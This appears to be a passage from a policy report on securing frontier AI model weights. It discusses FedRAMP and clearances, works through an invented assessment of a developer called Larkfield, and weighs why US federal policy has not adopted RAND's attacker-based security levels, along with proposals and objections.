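FedRAMP already works much like the second option. A cloud provider writes a security plan and hires an accredited firm to assess the service. An agency reviews the results, then FedRAMP does, and other agencies can reuse the approval.

In GAO's *Cloud Security* (2024), eight providers estimated that FedRAMP approval had cost them between $300,000 and $3.7 million each. The figures are hard to compare because one provider's $367,000 covered only the outside assessor, while a small company's $3 million included labor and upgrades. Sponsoring agencies estimated their costs at $12,000 to $706,000 per service. FedRAMP (2025) wrote that the whole process had taken new providers two to three years, and that it had since cut its own final review to under 30 days.

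The program is changing again. FedRAMP's *Propelling Change* (2026) introduced rules that become mandatory for everyone in January 2027 and a faster route, called 20x, that relies on more measurable evidence. Davis Wright Tremaine's *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026* (2026) explains that classes B, C and D replace the low, moderate and high levels, and that a new class A is for providers working toward a higher class. A pilot of class D on the 20x route should begin by March 2027, according to FedScoop. Providers will largely define and justify their own security methods, according to Crowell & Moring's *Time for a Change*. Measurable evidence would suit Larkfield's limit on outgoing data, since a machine can report daily totals, but it would be little help in judging whether an engineer would take a bribe.

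FedRAMP approval is little evidence that a developer's model weights are secure, because it protects agencies' information in the cloud service. Mitch and colleagues point out that developers can offer models through approved services without applying all the controls to their own development systems. Agencies may also find it hard to ask for more security. FedRAMP's *Agency Use* (2026), a preview of the new rules, bars them from adding security requirements to a certified service unless the agency's head or a delegate finds a demonstrable need.

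A ProPublica investigation shows how an approval can go wrong. In 2020, FedRAMP's reviewers asked Microsoft for diagrams showing how it encrypts data moving through GCC High, a cloud service for sensitive government work. After years of answers they considered incomplete, the reviewers concluded in late 2024 that they had little choice but to approve the service, largely because agencies were already using it. The approval came with a warning to buyers. According to a former reviewer, two assessment firms that Microsoft had hired told FedRAMP privately that they couldn't get the information they needed. One of them, Kratos, stands by its official recommendation, and Microsoft says that it provided comprehensive documentation and that its products meet the requirements. The approval left open whether the service was secure. FedRAMP now has about two dozen employees and a budget of $10 million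 a year.

Facility clearances are stricter. A company needs one to handle classified information, and the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency oversees the company's security. The government can end the clearance, and people who deliberately mishandle secrets can go to prison. A security manager told Mitch and colleagues that the rules were easier to follow because they were detailed, but many small companies find them a serious barrier. Personnel clearances would be a bigger obstacle for frontier developers, because they require US citizenship and AI research relies heavily on foreign-born staff. The agency also had a large backlog of investigations in 2025. Like CMMC, the scheme protects the government's information, so it would not normally cover Larkfield's own weights.

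### Checking Larkfield

Suppose the government adopts RAND's option for federal use and Larkfield applies on behalf of its Pentagon center. The details here are invented.

1. The FedRAMP office decides that the data call for the middle tier, SL4. Larkfield offers only the Pentagon center for assessment, but the assessor adds the other two because they hold the same weights.
2. The assessor writes down the attacker, a team of 100 with $10 million, a year and an employee's login. Larkfield will fail if the testers can remove a decoy file as large as the weights.
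3. Larkfield submits its security plan. Inspectors find the limiting hardware on the training center's main connection, and a year of logs shows that 61 gigabytes left, well under the limit.
4. Twelve testers spend eight months attacking. In the fifth month they find a maintenance line that the plan omits and that bypasses the hardware. They send out the decoy at 100 megabits a second, which takes 44 hours, and nobody notices until it has gone.
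5. The assessor finds that Larkfield does not meet SL4. Larkfield removes the line, and the testers fail in a second eight-month attempt.

The second result is good news, but it doesn't show that Larkfield can withstand an OC4 operation. Twelve people working for eight months is eight person-years of effort, and the standard's attacker has 100. The assessor should report the size of the team, how long it worked, what access it started with and how far it got, and let the FedRAMP office decide whether that is enough.

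### Signs of a paper pass

Without the test attack, Larkfield would have passed the first time, with a tidy plan, real hardware and clean logs. A congressional aide or a customer reading an assessment can look for these warning signs:

- The assessment covers fewer copies of the weights than the developer holds.
- The evidence consists of policies and descriptions, with no settings, measurements or diagrams.
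- The test excluded methods that a real thief would probably try, such as tricking employees or entering through a supplier.
- Nobody checked the assessor's tools. An assessor can plant a known flaw and see whether they find it.
- The developer chose and paid the assessor, and serious findings in the draft are missing from the final version. FedRAMP (2026) holds providers responsible for the accuracy of their evidence even when they hire somebody else to help, but that doesn't make the assessor independent.
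- Officials approved the developer after customers had come to depend on it, with important questions still open.
- The result is a level or a grade, with no description of the attacker that the testers imitated.

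## Why federal policy has not adopted attacker-based levels for weights

RAND published its five security levels for model weights in 2024. By December 2026, no federal law or guidance document had adopted them or set comparable ones for frontier developers in general. No official seems to have publicly explained why, so analysts have to infer the reasons. Officials have explained related choices, such as keeping reviews of new models voluntary.

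| Possible reason | Have officials stated it? | Would it also rule out voluntary levels? |
|---|---|---|
| Preference for voluntary cooperation, and fear of slowing companies | Yes, about reviews before release | Partly: a later government could make them mandatory |
| NIST's flexible, risk-based approach | Yes, about guidance on misuse | Partly |
| Authority divided among agencies | No, but reporters and think tanks describe it | Partly: somebody has to write them |
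| Secret knowledge of attackers | No, though officials classify a related test | No |
| Doubt about reaching SL5 at a bearable cost | Not about weights | Only at the top |
| Support for published weights | They state the support but do not connect it to levels | No |

NIST could publish attacker-based security levels for model weights as voluntary guidance, as it does with most of its work. A dislike of regulation therefore explains only part of why federal policy has not adopted them.

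### The postponed order and the preference for cooperation

On 21 May 2026, President Trump called off the signing of an executive order on advanced AI while technology executives were on their way to the White House to attend. He told reporters that the United States was leading China and that he wanted nothing "to get in the way of that lead", according to Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026). The draft would have let developers give the government access to their most capable models up to 90 days before other partners. Anthropic and OpenAI had indicated their support.

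David Sacks, who had stepped down as the White House's AI czar in March, called the president to object, as did Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg. According to a Politico story cited in Kahn (2026), *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order*, Sacks feared that voluntary vetting would work as a licensing regime and slow releases, and that a future administration could easily make it mandatory. Other accounts are less certain. An unnamed source told Axios that Trump "just hates regulation", while Gizmodo's *Here’s the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet* repeats a report that the top executives could not attend.

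Trump signed a very similar order 12 days later. The period of government access fell from 90 days to 30, and the Commerce Secretary joined the officials responsible for the framework. The clause ruling out mandatory licensing was already in the draft that Gizmodo printed. Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* links the postponement to industry concerns about overregulation. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, says Sacks may have won the battle over timing but "lost the war".

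The dispute is only indirect evidence about weights, because neither version required developers to secure them and so nobody had to argue against such a duty. Sacks's worry about delayed releases also applies poorly to a security duty, since a limit on outgoing data at Larkfield's training center might annoy researchers without delaying a release. His other worry applies better, because NIST would do most of the drafting for a mandatory rule if it published voluntary levels. An opponent of regulation might therefore prefer that the levels did not exist.

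The administration generally prefers working with AI companies to regulating them. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reports that the vice president praised this approach. When the economic adviser Kevin Hassett suggested licensing AI models much as the government approves drugs, the White House chief of staff publicly rebuked him. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reports that the leading developers saw partnership as a way to avoid "more draconian steps".

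But the same administration has coerced developers when it wanted to. In June 2026 it barred foreigners from using Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, a ban that the Brennan Center (2026) called chaotic. *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* (Kelley and DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that by 1 July the Commerce Department was about to lift its export controls on that model and on Mythos 5. Under pressure from the administration, OpenAI first released its GPT-5.6 models only to organizations that the government had vetted (RANE, *From Laissez Faire to Licensing*, 2026). The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* concludes that the review framework is "voluntary" in name only.

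These episodes suggest that officials are sometimes willing to impose a burden on a frontier developer. They may be more willing to intervene over who can *use* a model, because the danger is visible and a single decision can address it. Security levels would require years of routine supervision, and their success would be invisible.

The president's legal authority is also limited. Just Security points out that the president could have created a mandatory licensing system only by relying on an existing statute, which the order does not do, or by getting a new one from Congress. A compulsory security standard for every developer would probably face the same problem. Public opinion does not look like an obstacle. In a May 2026 poll of Republican voters by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, 79 percent wanted the government to test models before release and 87 percent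 wanted it to be able to block dangerous ones. The poll did not cover theft, but it suggests that the resistance comes from a fairly small group with access to the president.

Cooperation has become somewhat more formal since then. On 3 December, the administration's AI task force and company leaders set deadlines for four goals of the September accord. A Semafor report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) calls the accord nonbinding. According to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026), the six companies are to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December and have set January dates for control standards and board reviews. The companies could include a protection level for weights in those standards, although the accord does not call for one.

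### NIST's habits and the contest among agencies

NIST says it leaves choices to companies because methods for managing misuse are still immature and developers differ. The think tank R Street holds a similar view of AI policy in general. Its *Cyber and National Security Implications of America's AI Action Plan* calls for "flexible, risk-based solutions" as the technology changes, though it does not discuss security levels for weights.

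NIST has written graded standards before, despite its preference for flexibility. Its control baselines are graded by potential harm and open to adjustment, and its standard for cryptographic modules has numbered levels, so it can combine a fixed scale with local judgment. Its tradition of flexibility therefore explains why a first NIST document on weights would be voluntary and adaptable, but not why it would omit levels based on the attacker.

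The agencies have also disagreed about who should be in charge. Kahn cites a Washington Post report of heated arguments before the May postponement, in which the Commerce Department wanted CAISI to keep leading model testing and the intelligence agencies wanted to take over. Meanwhile, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was leading much of the response to Mythos. An industry source asked Axios what expertise the Treasury had in finding and fixing AI security flaws, which is usually work for CISA and NIST.

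Writing an attacker-based standard requires knowledge that is spread across several agencies. The NSA knows how foreign services break into networks, and NIST knows how to write standards that companies can use. CAISI has the working relationships with developers, but its experts may not have access to the classified information they would need. In July 2025, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, asked for clear roles for CISA and the NSA in protecting industry from foreign states.

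Divided authority can delay a standard, but it is not enough to prevent one. The NSA, CISA and the FBI have written joint guidance with several foreign governments. Order 14409 also gives the NSA's director the final decision on which models are covered. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that this gives the director too much authority, because the same official helps set the standard and applies it, with no outside check.

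### Secrets, costs and published weights

Secrecy could explain why a public document would not describe the best attackers. If the NSA wrote that a foreign service could defeat a certain kind of encrypted chip, that service would learn what the NSA knows. The administration is cautious in this area. The test for covered models is classified, and *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) noted in mid-October that the whole review framework was still unpublished.

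However, a level can be defined without revealing attackers' techniques. RAND described its attackers by staff, time, budget and starting access without exposing any secrets. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* suggests a similar division for model reviews, with classified tests and a public screen from which developers can tell whether they are under review. Secrecy is therefore a poor reason for having no levels, since attackers' methods could go in a classified annex.

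Cost is a more serious obstacle, but mainly for SL5. RAND judged that nobody could reach that level in 2024, so a government that required it immediately would in effect be ordering developers to stop. Officials have not publicly given this as a reason for avoiding levels, and the Action Plan even calls for government data centers that can resist the most capable states. SL2 and SL3 use far more ordinary measures, so a government worried about cost could set those levels and leave SL5 for later.

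Federal policy explicitly supports openly published weights. The Action Plan (AGORA copy) argues that open models help startups avoid dependence on one supplier, let businesses and agencies keep sensitive data to themselves, and allow researchers to repeat experiments. *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) reports that the August framework exempts American open-weight models.

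Support for publishing weights does not conflict with guarding weights that a developer chooses to keep private. The withdrawn export rule covered only unpublished weights, as does the July text of the FRONTIER Act. But if another developer publishes an equally dangerous model, the government must either restrict publication or admit that guarding the private model achieves little. A set of attacker-based levels would force the government to make that choice publicly. This may be one reason to avoid writing them, though that is an inference and no official has said so.

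The Institute for Security and Technology, which convened the SL5 task force, argued in its statement on the Action Plan that open software is a poor guide to open weights, and called for a serious national security discussion about the limits of openness (IST, 2025).

The preference for cooperation has the best direct evidence of these explanations, and it accounts well for the lack of a binding rule. The other explanations are probably also needed to account for the lack of even voluntary levels. No agency has had both the knowledge and a clear assignment to write such levels, and an agency that tried would have had to address the question of open models.

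### Nevo's sprint to SL5

*A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, by Sella Nevo, lead author of RAND's 2024 report, is the most detailed proposal for federal action. It proposes a national program of two to three years, which the White House's National Security Council and science office would coordinate. The program would aim to give the country "optionality", the ability to protect AI systems at SL5 without having to use that ability at once.

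Nevo argues that government should be involved because companies will underinvest in security. A developer bears only part of the harm from a theft or act of sabotage, and one that spends heavily on security falls behind rivals that do not. As evidence, he cites the companies' own policies at the time. Google DeepMind planned only SL2 for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties. OpenAI had committed to no specific security measures for models that would make biological or chemical terrorism significantly more likely. Companies revise these policies, so the examples may be out of date, but the incentives have not changed.

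| Area | Main federal bodies | Proposed work |
|---|---|---|
| Software | NSA, CISA, DARPA (the Pentagon's research agency) | Audit developers' code; replace insecure parts; prove mathematically that critical software behaves as intended |
| Hardware | National Science Foundation, DARPA, Commerce Department | Develop tamper-resistant components; trace where parts come from |
| Staff | CISA, Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency | Screen people with sensitive access; protect them from threats |
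| Buildings | Pentagon, Energy Department, CAISI | Study, test and then build SL5 data centers |
| Operations | NSA, Cyber Command, CIA and other intelligence agencies | Attack important AI systems every three months as a test; share intelligence |

Under the building program, agencies would first study whether existing sites could be converted and what a new one would need. They would then run small pilot centers that can serve a model but not train one from scratch. Finally, the Pentagon or the Energy Department would lead construction of full-size centers, which the government would own and operate through partnerships with companies, much as it does with the national laboratories.

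Nevo estimates that the full-size centers would cost "tens of billions" of dollars, at least a thousand times CAISI's yearly budget. He doesn't estimate the total cost of the sprint or the cost of the pilots alone, though the pilots would probably be far cheaper than the full-size centers. Congress could fund the study and the pilots first, then decide about the rest once it had better cost estimates.

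The pilot centers would also give Larkfield a place to secure weights in an emergency. If it discovered after training that its successor model was extremely dangerous, it could move the weights into a pilot center and keep serving government users from there. But Larkfield would have to delete the copies in its ordinary data centers, and the move would come too late if someone had stolen the weights during training.

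The proposal would make SL5 possible, but Nevo leaves open whether the government should later require the new protections, reward their use or leave them voluntary.

### What other supporters want

IST agrees with Nevo that protecting only the government's own data centers is not enough. It welcomed the Action Plan's standards for military and intelligence sites but said private frontier developers need such protection too. Its SL5 task force has since produced a draft standard, which a government that accepted the argument could build on.

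IAPS researchers have focused on what the government can provide, asking for a federal program to share threat information, specialized test attacks on companies, and faster declassification of intelligence. One of them, Bill Anderson-Samways, also recommended that contractors use secure data centers for any AI they deploy for the military or intelligence agencies. He would extend that requirement to training and fine-tuning, so it would cover Larkfield's first data center as well as its third. The researchers did not ask for a general set of security levels for commercial weights.

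Rosen and O'Brien, in *IAPS Reacts to the White House Executive Order*, welcomed Order 14409 in June 2026 but wanted legislation to follow. Two of their suggestions would matter for any system of levels. They said the NSA should consider models that companies use only internally, and that the designation of covered models should account for dangers other than hacking, such as help with biological weapons. Without the first change, a developer could keep its most valuable model outside the system by not releasing it.

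### The case against fixed levels

Few critics have written specifically about attacker-based levels for weights. Most objections come from wider debates about AI regulation or from experience with other security schemes.

One concern is that attacker-based levels would become outdated, though more slowly than lists of security measures, because AI changes what attackers can do. Nevo warns that AI models will increasingly strengthen attackers with few resources. Ten criminals with $1 million and a very capable hacking model may soon manage what once took a much larger team. The requirement to withstand them would stay the same on paper, but meeting it would cost more. Regulators would therefore have to repeat the tests with current tools and might have to reconsider which models need which level.

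Fixed levels could also burden small developers more than large ones. If meeting SL3 cost every company $40 million a year, a hypothetical figure, it would take 1 percent of a $4 billion annual budget but 20 percent of a $200 million one. A rule based on the model's danger would exempt most small companies, since few of them train frontier models. It could not sensibly exempt a small company with a dangerous model, because thieves would target the company with the weakest security. Shared secure facilities could reduce such a company's costs, but it might then depend on a larger competitor or the government to store its weights.

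The Pentagon's experience with contractors' self-assessments shows that companies can comply only on paper. Nevo proposes that government teams regularly attack companies' systems using methods that commercial testers cannot copy, and that companies be required to fix the weaknesses found. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* would place federal examiners inside companies with full access to test whether safeguards protect a model from theft. Both proposals need skilled people, and the government is already short of them. As a partial remedy for Order 14409's model tests, the Federation of American Scientists proposes that federally funded research centers, which have secure sites and do not depend on developers' money, could do the assessments while agencies keep the final decision. The same centers could assess the security of weights.

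Vague promises are at least as easy to meet on paper as attacker-based levels, so the risk of paper compliance is a better argument for requiring test attacks than for rejecting levels.

Some opponents fear that officials would abuse their power over developers. The James Madison Institute argues that vetting models before release gives the White House immense leverage, which an administration could use to extract concessions. A published level with a clear pass mark would leave officials less room to do this than case-by-case decisions do. Kahn reports, for example, that officials scrutinized the expansion of access to Mythos more closely than access to GPT-5.5, although tests had found the two almost equally capable. But the fear is reasonable for Nevo's full-size centers, because a government that owned the only buildings secure enough for the best models could pressure a developer by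 threatening to cut off its access to those buildings.

The strongest objection is that levels may be premature. IST itself conceded in 2025 that the models available then might not yet need strict security, and RAND's experts disagreed about the measures for the upper levels. Supporters reply that secure buildings and chips take years to prepare, so waiting for proof that models are dangerous would leave them unprotected when that proof arrives. IST's concession is also weaker now, because less than a year later the White House was blocking wider access to Mythos on national security grounds. A model considered too dangerous for most companies to use is presumably dangerous enough to protect from theft.

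The case for setting SL2 and SL3 now is strong, because the measures are familiar and RAND's experts largely agreed about SL2. For SL5, the evidence supports research, pilots and describing the attacker, but not yet a deadline for every frontier developer.

Fear of falling behind China can also support arguments both for and against stricter security. RANE's analysts warn that recent restrictions on releasing and exporting models could slow American innovation and help Chinese rivals, but theft would help those rivals faster. Nevo argues that developing security tools does not in itself slow AI progress, which is true of the research but less so of using the tools. An isolated network would slow Larkfield's researchers, and the government should consider that before requiring one.

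### Section 1513 as a test of the explanations

Congress has accepted a form of graded protection in one case. Section 1513 requires the Pentagon to set its strictest requirements, those for the most capable AI it buys, at roughly the standard for national security systems. The same act gives the NSA a duty to publish guidance, but Congress dropped the playbook bills' question about security levels from that duty. Under section 1513, the government is a customer, and a developer can refuse the contract. The playbook's question was how far the government should be involved in private development, even at companies that sell it nothing.

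The contrast supports the voluntary-cooperation explanation, since legislators seem more comfortable setting levels when the government is buying AI than when it is regulating it. It also counts against the idea that Congress considers strong protection for AI impossible or too expensive in principle, although Congress did tell the Pentagon to weigh security against slower development.

Section 1513 is one clause of a very long defense act that most members vote on as a whole, so it is limited evidence of what Congress thinks about levels. It also avoids several of the other obstacles because a single department is in charge, its staff can read classified intelligence, and the department can choose which models to buy without settling the debate about open weights. Congress may therefore have accepted levels there because they were practical, not only because they were voluntary. Congress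 also left the hardest parts, the number of levels and the description of each attacker, to the Pentagon.

The Pentagon's framework should provide better evidence. If it sets several levels and describes an attacker for each, then technical doubt and secrecy were never real barriers, and the absence of similar levels for other developers is mostly a political choice. If the Pentagon also settles for a general list of controls, despite its buying power and access to intelligence, then the difficulty of writing attacker-based levels is a larger part of the reason.
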